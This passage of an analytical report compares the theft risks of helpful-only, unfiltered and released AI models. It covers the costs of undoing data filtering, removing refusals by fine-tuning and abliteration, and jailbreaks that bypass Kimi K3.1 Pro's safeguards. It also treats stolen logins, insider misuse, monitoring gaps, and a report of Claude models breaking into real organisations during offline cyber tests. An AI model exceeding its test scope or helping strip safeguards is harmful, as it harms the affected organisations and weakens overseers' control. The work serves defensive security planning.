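Reversing the filter is cheap, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full training runs took close to ten hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip. At $5 an hour, that is about $50. They put the cost of reversing the filter at under $100, assuming that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues were right to emphasise how much longer their filter lasted than the alternatives, but a $100 cost is unlikely to deter someone capable of stealing from a leading AI company.

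Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations would affect viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers then trained the models on the missing sequences. Even for the largest model, full recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing. Recovery slightly worsened performance on other proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

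A mid-sized model relearned some proteins faster than others. Its performance on the most worrying ones, those from viruses that infect humans and from influenza A, was back to normal by the first check. Its performance on proteins from a group that includes viruses of bacteria took the longest to recover.

The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. But a crude extrapolation suggests that a well-funded thief could still afford it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If costs grew in proportion to size, the two estimates above would imply a cost between $20,000 and $75,000 for a model that large. Nobody has tried it, and the figure leaves out staff, failed attempts and the difficulty of training such a large model. The evidence on how costs grow also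 conflicts. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

Finding the right training data may be a bigger problem than paying for computing. Maiwald and colleagues could get protein sequences easily because most are public, but they warn that data on other subjects may be harder to find. Their filtered models also did not infer the missing material from what remained. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families. They suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models.

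A developer's filter searches an enormous body of text for dangerous documents and removes them from the training data. If the developer saved a copy of those documents, it would be close to a ready-made dataset for retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used the same collection of biology papers to write their list of flagged terms and, later, to attack their filtered models. A thief who took the removed documents along with the weights would have much less searching to do.

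### Supplying the missing documents

A thief may not need to retrain the model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented filtering. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

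This is weaker evidence than the retraining results. The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. Success shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that it can diagnose a failed experiment from twenty papers that each cover part of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool could look up the documents without the model, so the model would probably add little in those cases.

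That reassurance probably applies less to today's models, which can work through far more material than the small models in the study. A capable model that lacks some specialist facts might still know what to search for and how to combine what it finds. However, documents are a poor source of the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way for developers to benefit from the same weakness. A company could keep specialist knowledge out of its model and store it in a separate database that only trusted users could consult. Someone who stole the weights, even those of a helpful-only version, would not get the database. The developer would have to protect the database too, but could keep it apart from the weights.

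### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering has a smaller effect when the dangerous skill is closely related to a useful one. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. According to Maier, the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security material in mid-training, an intermediate stage that uses selected data. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

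Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Within three attempts, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.

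The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking. Even without the security material, it solved 81% of the tasks, almost 48 percentage points more than Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). General practice at reading, writing and debugging code probably accounts for much of that improvement, since exploiting a flaw requires all three. Casper and colleagues had already listed as an open problem whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive security work.

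Moonshot's comparison also shows how an unfiltered version can be more capable than a helpful-only one. A helpful-only model made from the released K3.1 Pro would have had the same gaps in its security training. The unfiltered version did not have those gaps, whether or not it refused some requests. Moonshot has not said whether it kept that version. Stealing it would have gained a hacker fairly little, though, because anyone could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

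It is unclear how much a thief would have to spend to restore the missing 9.5 points. The studies of biology and medicine measured how quickly models relearned facts and patterns from text, but Moonshot also removed practice at security tasks. To replace that practice, a thief would need to build such tasks, run the model on them many times and check the results. Such practice barely helped gpt-oss, although a model as capable as K3.1 Pro might learn more from it.

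### When an unfiltered version exists

Whether there is an unfiltered version to steal depends largely on when the developer applied the safeguard. Unlearning starts from a model that still has the knowledge, so that model exists unless the developer deletes it. If the developer instead filters the data before pretraining, an unfiltered version requires a second pretraining run on the full data. O'Brien and colleagues could afford a second run for their comparison because their models were small. A frontier developer would have to repeat one of the most expensive parts of making its product, so it is more likely to make such comparisons with smaller models, which are less attractive to thieves.

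An unfiltered version costs much less to train when the filtering happens at a later stage. Moonshot could start from the existing Kimi K3 and repeat only the later training, with and without the security material. A developer that measures the effect of its filter this way also produces a more dangerous model than the one it intends to release.

Newer methods could let developers deliberately produce a restricted and a full version of a model from one training run. Maiwald and colleagues describe techniques that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model's weights during pretraining, so that the developer can remove that part before releasing the model to the public. Trusted users, such as biologists, might be allowed to use the full version. Somebody who stole the restricted weights would not get the removed part. The full weights would need stronger protection, even if the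 full model had thorough refusal training.

The theft of a full model that complied with every request would be worse than the theft of either a full model that refuses or a helpful-only version of the restricted model. Developers may have good reason to make such a model, because measuring how much danger their filtering removes requires comparing filtered and unfiltered models that will both attempt the questions.

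## What it costs to remove refusals from a stolen released model

A stolen released model comes with its refusals, but the thief does not have to keep them. Researchers and hobbyists have been removing refusals from open-weight models since 2023, often for less than the price of a laptop. If a thief could do the same to a stolen Claude or GPT model, the helpful-only version would be worth little more than the released one, and developers would have little reason to guard it more closely. This argument is strong for a thief with skilled staff but weaker for others.

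### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.1

Meta gave Llama 2-Chat, its open-weight chatbot model of 2023, extensive safety training. Later that year, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, on examples of compliance with harmful requests. They used a single AI chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples. To test the result, they wrote examples of harmful requests and had GPT-4 produce variations on them, which gave a set of 783. The original model refused 744 of these and the retrained one refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, rose from 62% to 63%, so the retraining did no visible damage.

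Llama 2 is a weak model by today's standards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, examines how removal works as models grow. It compares Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers multiplied each model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on harmless questions about related subjects. A model that complies with 5% of the requests and gets 80% of the questions right scores 0.04. If someone raises its compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.76. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

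Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The difference in danger between the original and altered models therefore grew with size. The larger originals looked no more dangerous than the smaller ones because their refusals had improved along with their knowledge, but better refusals gave no protection against someone who could change the weights.

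*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), also from FAR.AI, provides the closest public evidence on closed models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have let customers fine-tune some of their models. The customer supplies training examples and can query the resulting private version, but never receives the weights. Murphy and colleagues used these services to train models on harmful examples combined with jailbreak prompts. The average job cost $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Making a helpful-only version of GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, took ten minutes of engineering time and less than an hour overall. The average job on open-weight models took 15 minutes.

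A thief who had the weights would have an easier time than Murphy and colleagues did, because nobody would screen the thief's training data. Some of the services the researchers used did screen it, so they had to mix a few harmful examples into a lot of harmless text. Google's service did not, so they could also train two Gemini models on harmful examples alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored about 50 percentage points higher on their measure of harmfulness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, on which the diluted training had already worked, scored 10 to 20 points higher.

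Murphy and colleagues argue that companies should treat releasing any fine-tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities that will help with any request. If they are right, stealing a released model is nearly as bad as stealing a helpful-only one. But whether the twin has the same abilities depends on how well someone removes the refusals.

### What the altered model loses

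The two main ways to remove refusals are to train the model further on examples of compliance and to edit its weights directly, without training, which is called abliteration. Halloran (2026) tested both in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, using jailbreak-tuning as the training method. The tests covered six open-weight models with between 4 billion and 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary assistants and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

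Retraining lowered the models' performance on seven tests of general ability by an average of 13.4%, compared with 2.2% for direct editing. When the models summarised long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points after retraining and fell by about 2 points after direct editing. All six edited models gave more help with cyberattacks than the originals did, but three of the retrained models gave less. A criminal who retrained a stolen model could therefore end up with one that refused less but was also less useful for crime.

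Neither method removed the refusals completely. Direct editing lowered one Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98.4% to 9.9%, but lowered a small Qwen reasoning model's rate only from 81.2% to 70.6%. Even if Halloran had used the better method for each model, the six models would still have refused between 10% and 35% of the requests. The Qwen result suggests that refusals may be hard to remove from the leading models, which now also reason before answering.

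Halloran's study probably makes removal look harder than it would be for a capable thief, because it used one fixed recipe for each method and did not adjust it to each model. The retraining data was also mostly harmless filler, the kind Murphy and colleagues needed to get past the screening. Others have removed refusals from reasoning models more successfully. OpenAI removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss, and Zhao and Dong did the same with Qwen3-32B, with a modest loss of quality.

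The choice of tool also makes a large difference. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compares four direct-editing tools across 16 models. Changes in the models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average and took 2 to 20 minutes per model. Someone who can try several tools and test the results should be able to avoid the worst outcomes.

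Testing the results takes some skill, however. In *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier FAR.AI report, one altered version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, higher than the version the researchers chose to report. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were much worse. An inexperienced thief might have picked that version because it had the best score.

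Dombrowski and colleagues found the same difference between methods. Their retrained models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, while direct editing made little difference. The loss from retraining shrank as the models got larger. If that continues, a stolen frontier model would lose less than the small models used in most of these studies.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

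*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest test so far. The researchers tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which used only harmless training data. For each combination of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful tampered model that had lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

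The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models reached scores above 0.74, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Even the harmless training made the models more compliant.

The limit on lost quality makes these results more convincing than a count of refusals would be. When Hossain and colleagues removed that limit and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would agree to help with a weapon but would be much less capable of helping.

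At Murphy and colleagues' average of 15 minutes per job, forty trials would take ten hours, most of it unattended. A competent thief would realistically run this many, so testing only a single fixed recipe underestimates the danger.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, and a company could hardly sell a model that damaged. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks. Some worked against an attack deliberately limited to few training steps and very little harmful data, but a thief would have no reason to accept those limits. Against this weakened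 attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

### The market in altered models

Removing refusals required someone who understood how language models work internally, until a free tool released in November 2025 automated the process. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says the job once belonged to a senior employee at a leading lab and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. By that month, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, meaning models whose refusals have been removed, up from about 600 in 2024.

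*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), gives a more careful count. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the company found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, by any method, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made of such models. At least 1,055 producers made the originals. Output averaged about 89 a month before the automated tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. An AI model sorted the listings, so the exact totals may be off, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise.

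Businesses sell these models as well. Venice.ai commissioned a model from a well-known hobbyist that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and offers an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. A Californian startup called Abliteration sells an edited version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The edited version went on sale the month after Z.ai released the original, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The startup says the model's reasoning and coding abilities are unchanged. This is a seller's claim, but Halloran's results for direct editing make it plausible.

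Some of this demand is criminal. Of 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or something similar. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots.

This evidence strongly suggests that a group capable of robbing a leading AI company could find somebody to remove refusals. It is weaker evidence that the work would go smoothly on a frontier model. About 41% of the models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer. Many of the people who produced them probably ran a tool that somebody else had written for a popular model, and that tool might not work on a stolen model with an unfamiliar design.

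### Are frontier models harder to alter?

Most of the models in these studies are far smaller and less capable than the ones a thief would want. Even the closest open-weight models are still behind. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. None of the removal studies covers a model that strong, so their results might not apply to one.

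The limited evidence on size suggests that these attacks also work on larger models. In a few extra tests by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 under the same kind of attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model did about as badly as the 8-billion-weight one. Dombrowski and colleagues successfully retrained a compressed version of the 405-billion-weight Llama, but could not apply direct editing to it.

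For the very largest open-weight models, removing refusals may not be necessary. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places in the 3-trillion-parameter class (parameters are, roughly, weights), complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, raised that to as much as 99.4% using a short, fixed piece of text, without changing the weights. A thief running a stolen model would control all the text it receives and would have no classifiers to get past. However, as Murphy and colleagues point out, answers to jailbreak prompts are often worse than the model's normal ones, so a thief might still prefer to alter the weights.

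OpenAI makes its helpful-only models by retraining finished ones, so a thief who did the same would be using an approach known to work on frontier models. The thief would lack OpenAI's training system and its experience with the model, but this would affect the quality of the result more than whether refusals could be removed.

Computing would cost more for a frontier model but would still be affordable. If Lermen and colleagues' $200 grew in proportion to the number of weights, one attempt on a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $8,000, and 40 attempts about $320,000. This estimate is rough because it excludes staff costs and the computing cost may not scale proportionally. The tools that Dombrowski and colleagues built can alter a model of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight high-end chips. A model nine times larger would need several such servers and different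 software, but a thief would already need many chips to run it.

Developers could try to make refusals harder to remove by training models to resist tampering. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the aim is to make the effort required closer to retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning. No method has reliably achieved this. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that two leading defences against retraining, TAR and SEAM, are also vulnerable to direct editing. Adding another defence to TAR worked relatively better against both kinds of attack.

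*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) finds that ordinary safety training has not become uniformly harder to remove. It compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors, using 972 harmful prompts. When the experimenters repeated the removal on the same model, the share of requests it still refused varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation makes a trend hard to detect, and it helps an attacker, who can repeat the process and keep the best result.

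More post-training does not reliably make a model harder to tamper with either. Hossain and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models resisted tampering slightly better than their base models, but that post-trained Llama 3 models resisted it less well than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

A company that keeps its weights secret has another reason not to invest in tamper resistance, which can make the product worse for every customer but is useful only if somebody steals the weights. A developer who expects theft might invest in it anyway, but a simple calculation shows that this would have an odd side effect.

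### A worked example

Suppose that a model's full abilities, put to harmful use, are worth v to a thief. A helpful-only version of quality h is worth hv as soon as the thief has it running. The released version is worth nothing for these purposes until the thief removes the refusals. That costs C and succeeds with probability q, and the altered model keeps a share r of the original's quality. On average, then, the released version is worth qrv − C. Subtracting this from hv gives the extra value of stealing the helpful-only version:

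(h − qr)v + C

The formula applies only if the thief thinks removal is worth attempting, which requires qrv to be greater than C. Otherwise the thief leaves the released model as it is, and the extra value is the full hv.

The table applies the formula to three thieves. The values, probabilities and qualities are invented. The costs are loosely based on the estimates above: $8,000 for the amateur's single attempt, $320,000 for the criminal group's 40 attempts, and $2 million for a state that also pays a team of specialists. h is 0.97 in every case, because developers' own helpful-only models have flaws.

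| Thief | v | q | r | C | Extra value | Share of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | $1 billion | 0.99 | 0.97 | $2 million | $11.7 million | 1.2% |
| Criminal group | $20 million | 0.80 | 0.90 | $320,000 | $5.3 million | 27% |
| Amateur | $100,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 | $8,000 | $81,000 | 81% |
| Amateur with a copy someone else has repaired | $100,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | $0 | $2,000 | 2% |

For the state, qr is 0.9603, so the helpful-only version is worth $9.7 million more (0.0097 of $1 billion), plus the $2 million saved. That is a tiny part of what the state gains from stealing either version, so it would probably take whichever one was easier to reach.

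The state's result is very sensitive to quality, with each percentage point worth $10 million, five times what the state spends on removal. If its specialists preserved only 90% of the model's quality instead of 97%, the helpful-only version would be worth an extra $81 million. For a rich thief, the removal studies' figures on lost test scores and false answers therefore matter more than the low prices they report. If the developer's helpful-only version were badly flawed, with h at 0.90, the state would instead do about $58 million better by taking the released model and repairing it itself.

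The criminal group's main problem is the one-in-five chance that it fails to remove the refusals. It could reduce this chance by hiring someone more skilled, and the market in altered models suggests that such people are not hard to find. Raising q, the probability of success, from 0.8 to 0.95 would cut the extra value of the helpful-only version by about half, to $2.6 million.

An amateur would gain the most in relative terms from stealing the helpful-only version, because it works immediately and they probably could not remove the refusals from the released model. But an amateur is the least likely of the three to break into a leading AI company.

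Suppose a developer's defence raised the cost of removal to $50 million. The criminal group would no longer attempt removal, because even a success would be worth less than $50 million. The released model would become useless to the group for harmful purposes, and the extra value of the helpful-only version would rise from $5.3 million to $19.4 million, the whole of hv. For the state, the extra value would rise to about $60 million. Good tamper resistance would therefore make the helpful-only version a more attractive target, because a thief who stole it would not have to defeat the defence.

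### If one person repairs a leaked model for everybody

If the stolen weights end up on the public internet, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, only one person has to remove the refusals successfully and share the result. An amateur who downloads the repaired copy pays nothing for the removal and faces no risk of failure. In the table's last row, the extra value of having the helpful-only version then falls from $81,000 to $2,000, which is the small difference in quality between that version and the repaired copy. The criminal group could use the same copy, and the extra value of the helpful-only version to the group would fall to $400,000.

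People already get altered open-weight models this way. 10a Labs found that most of the people who repackage these models are not the ones who produce them, and it found no sign that the two groups coordinate. The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, spread across different accounts, formats and websites, so deleting an original does not remove the model. Hugging Face or another host might act faster against stolen weights than against legally altered ones, but it could not delete the copies on people's own machines.

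In a public leak, the main advantage of the helpful-only version is that people could misuse it on the first day. With the released version, they would have to wait until someone had removed its refusals well. Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 came out within about a month or two of the original, and a volunteer with an automated tool might need only days. The wait could be longer if the model has an unfamiliar design that existing tools don't support.

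Amateurs would still have trouble running a model with trillions of weights, whichever version leaked. Even compressed, it would not fit on a laptop, so they would need someone with a data centre who was willing to host it and sell access, as Venice.ai and Abliteration do with models they can legally use.

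## Stolen access compared with stolen weights

A thief can misuse a model without copying it. Customers, staff and outside evaluators mostly reach a model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts text and returns the model's answers. The weights stay on the developer's machines. Software usually identifies itself to an endpoint with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the key can send the model any request its owner could.

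A well-funded thief who has the weights can train away a model's refusals at modest expense, but a thief who has only an access key cannot. For the thief with a key, a released model keeps its refusals and outer safeguards, while a helpful-only endpoint answers nearly everything from the first request. Customer fine-tuning services are a partial exception, because they let customers train away refusals without having the weights. Murphy and colleagues made their helpful-only GPT-4.1 this way, but the altered model stayed on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could delete it.

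Stolen access is also more practical for thieves with less money. Running a frontier model from stolen weights takes many expensive chips, whereas a thief can use a stolen login from a laptop while the developer pays for the computing.

The worked example for stolen weights needs only a small change to cover access. Suppose that unrestricted use of a model, for as long as the stolen access lasts, is worth a to a thief. A helpful-only endpoint of quality h is worth ha. The released model is worth sa, where s is the share of that value the thief can get despite the safeguards. The extra value of the helpful-only login is then:

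(h − s)a

If h is 0.97, as before, and s is an invented 0.30, the extra value of a helpful-only login is 67% of a. For the state in the earlier example, the extra value of helpful-only weights was 1.2% of what the model was worth, because the state could remove the refusals itself. If the thief is so good at jailbreaks that s is 0.90, the extra value of the login falls to 7% of a. The result depends mostly on how well the released model's safeguards work. As developers improve them, s falls and a helpful-only login becomes more attractive by comparison.

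### A stolen customer account

Anyone can open an account with Claude Fable, so a thief gains little by stealing one beyond the use of someone else's identity and payment details. A Mythos account is more valuable because Anthropic vets applicants and Mythos has fewer safeguards around the model, though it still has its refusal training.

A released model's safeguards do not stop all misuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, used indirect questioning to raise GPT-5's score on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 1.3% to 50.6%. They argue that developers should look for misuse across an account's whole history, since it may not be visible in a single request. A developer can do this only if the requests pass through its servers, as they do with a stolen account.

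The account's spending and usage limits also cap how much the thief can ask, and the owner may notice the bill. Once the developer knows about the theft, it can cancel the key within minutes. It can also tighten its classifiers for all accounts, including stolen ones it has not found yet.

### A stolen login to a helpful-only endpoint

A stolen employee or evaluator login can give a thief access to a model with far fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners use its models with reduced safeguards to measure the models' abilities accurately or do defensive work. Most of these arrangements probably involve models that still have their refusal training. A thief with a login to a helpful-only endpoint would not face that obstacle either.

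Whoever stole such a login could ask the model for a plan, report that a step had failed and ask what to try next. If the endpoint allowed it, the thief could also connect the model to other software and have it carry out tasks. But the thief would have to deal with the model's flaws, such as overoptimistic plans and guessed figures.

At an assumed 50 tokens a second, someone with stolen access could generate about 60 million tokens in two weeks from one uninterrupted stream, enough for 30,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. Usage limits would lower this figure and parallel requests would raise it. Somebody who wanted help with one weapon might get most of what they needed in a few days. Cutting off access after two weeks would do little to stop that person, but it would do much more to stop a group that needed the model continuously, for example to run a long hacking campaign.

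A developer can end stolen access by disabling the login, replacing the keys or shutting down the endpoint. Shutting down a helpful-only endpoint interrupts some testing, whereas shutting down the public product would cut off every customer. None of these measures would stop a thief from using stolen weights.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a login to a helpful-only model. The closest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited set of testers in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the release. The group used the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg saw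 screenshots and a live demonstration, and its source claimed the group could also use other unreleased models.

According to Fortune (2026), the group found the model by guessing its location, using information that hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor about Anthropic's past practices. Bloomberg's source said that the group had used Mythos Preview continually, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

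Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a regular public assessment of the dangers its models pose, confirms a similar incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the report. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a handful of contract data labellers employed by its vendors had obtained an API key through a security flaw and used it to run models for purposes unrelated to their jobs. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. Nobody took weights or customer data. It is unclear whether this was the incident Bloomberg had reported.

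Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, which is good evidence that a developer can end access theft quickly once it knows. But the access had lasted for weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider, so the case is much less reassuring about detection. Neither account mentions a helpful-only model, so the people involved probably still faced Mythos Preview's trained refusals.

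Another set of incidents, which did not involve stolen access, shows that problems on a testing endpoint can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but Anthropic says they were not the helpful-only versions. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

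Anthropic has since asked evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run in real time and to keep API keys outside the model's environment. The monitor compares the model's actions with the stated scope of the exercise, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model exceeds that scope. Requests made elsewhere with a stolen key would not pass through the evaluator's monitor, so the developer would also need to check where requests came from and whether they matched a scheduled test.

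### An insider with legitimate access

An insider can misuse a model without stealing a login. An employee who tests biological risks may have good reason to ask a helpful-only model about pathogens every day, so a harmful request may look much like their assigned work. The employee may also know where the company keeps its other variants and which activity it records. An insider with permission to train models could also remove the refusals from a version that still has them, which an outsider with a stolen key could not do.

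Anthropic's internal monitoring covers a lot of activity but is mainly designed to catch misbehaving models. According to the company's description, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), other Claude models review much of what internal coding agents do, looking for signs that a model is deceiving its user, sabotaging its task or weakening security. A helpful-only model that gives an employee an accurate answer about a toxin does none of these things. Conversations without tool use get much thinner coverage, through an inconsistent sample of 0.02% of all traffic. Anthropic logs most of the unmonitored traffic, so an investigator could review it later. The company may also have unpublished controls on insiders.

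Insiders include more than employees. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 people on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback could talk to its models without the biology classifiers. They generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted most of these people, and Anthropic concluded that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with a vendor. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they flagged.

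Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the others came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody blatantly exploited the gap, but weaker evidence about the exercises, because staff read only a small sample of them and a malicious contractor's questions would have been hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

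A developer can disable an insider's accounts as quickly as a stolen login, but it first has to suspect the person. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, cites a 2026 finding by the Ponemon Institute that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. A leading AI company might do better, but many insider incidents cause visible damage or loss, while someone who asks a model questions and remembers the answers causes neither.

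Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use that access to help cause a catastrophe. That case includes "accounting for internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", a description that fits a helpful-only endpoint. The recommended controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

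The passage is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It also applies only once AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. That seems late for helpful-only models, because an insider could use one to get help with a known biological weapon long before AI could replace a research team. The policy's recommendation at its earlier threshold for such weapons covers misuse of products and theft of weights, but not misuse of an internal endpoint.

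Anthropic's plan for the later threshold includes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. The think tank IAPS proposes in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that developers also report indicators of insider threats to regulators. These reports would be confidential, since a public account of the weaknesses would help the insiders.

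An insider with access to the weights could copy them, and disabling the insider's accounts would not recover the copy. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. Its computing clusters also now block outgoing traffic by default. These measures make it harder to turn temporary access into a permanent copy, but they do little about an employee who only asks the model questions.

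### Stealing answers that already exist

Some thieves may be able to get what they want from saved transcripts, without using the model. When a developer tests a helpful-only version on weapons-related questions, it has to keep at least some of the answers for experts to grade. These transcripts may contain the most dangerous text the model has produced. Like stolen weights, stolen transcripts cannot be recalled, but a thief needs no special hardware or skill to read them.

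A transcript is less useful than the model to an expert with an unusual problem, because the expert can't ask it follow-up questions. A novice might not spot the model's mistakes, so graded transcripts could be more useful to them than the model if the experts' corrections are stored with the transcripts.

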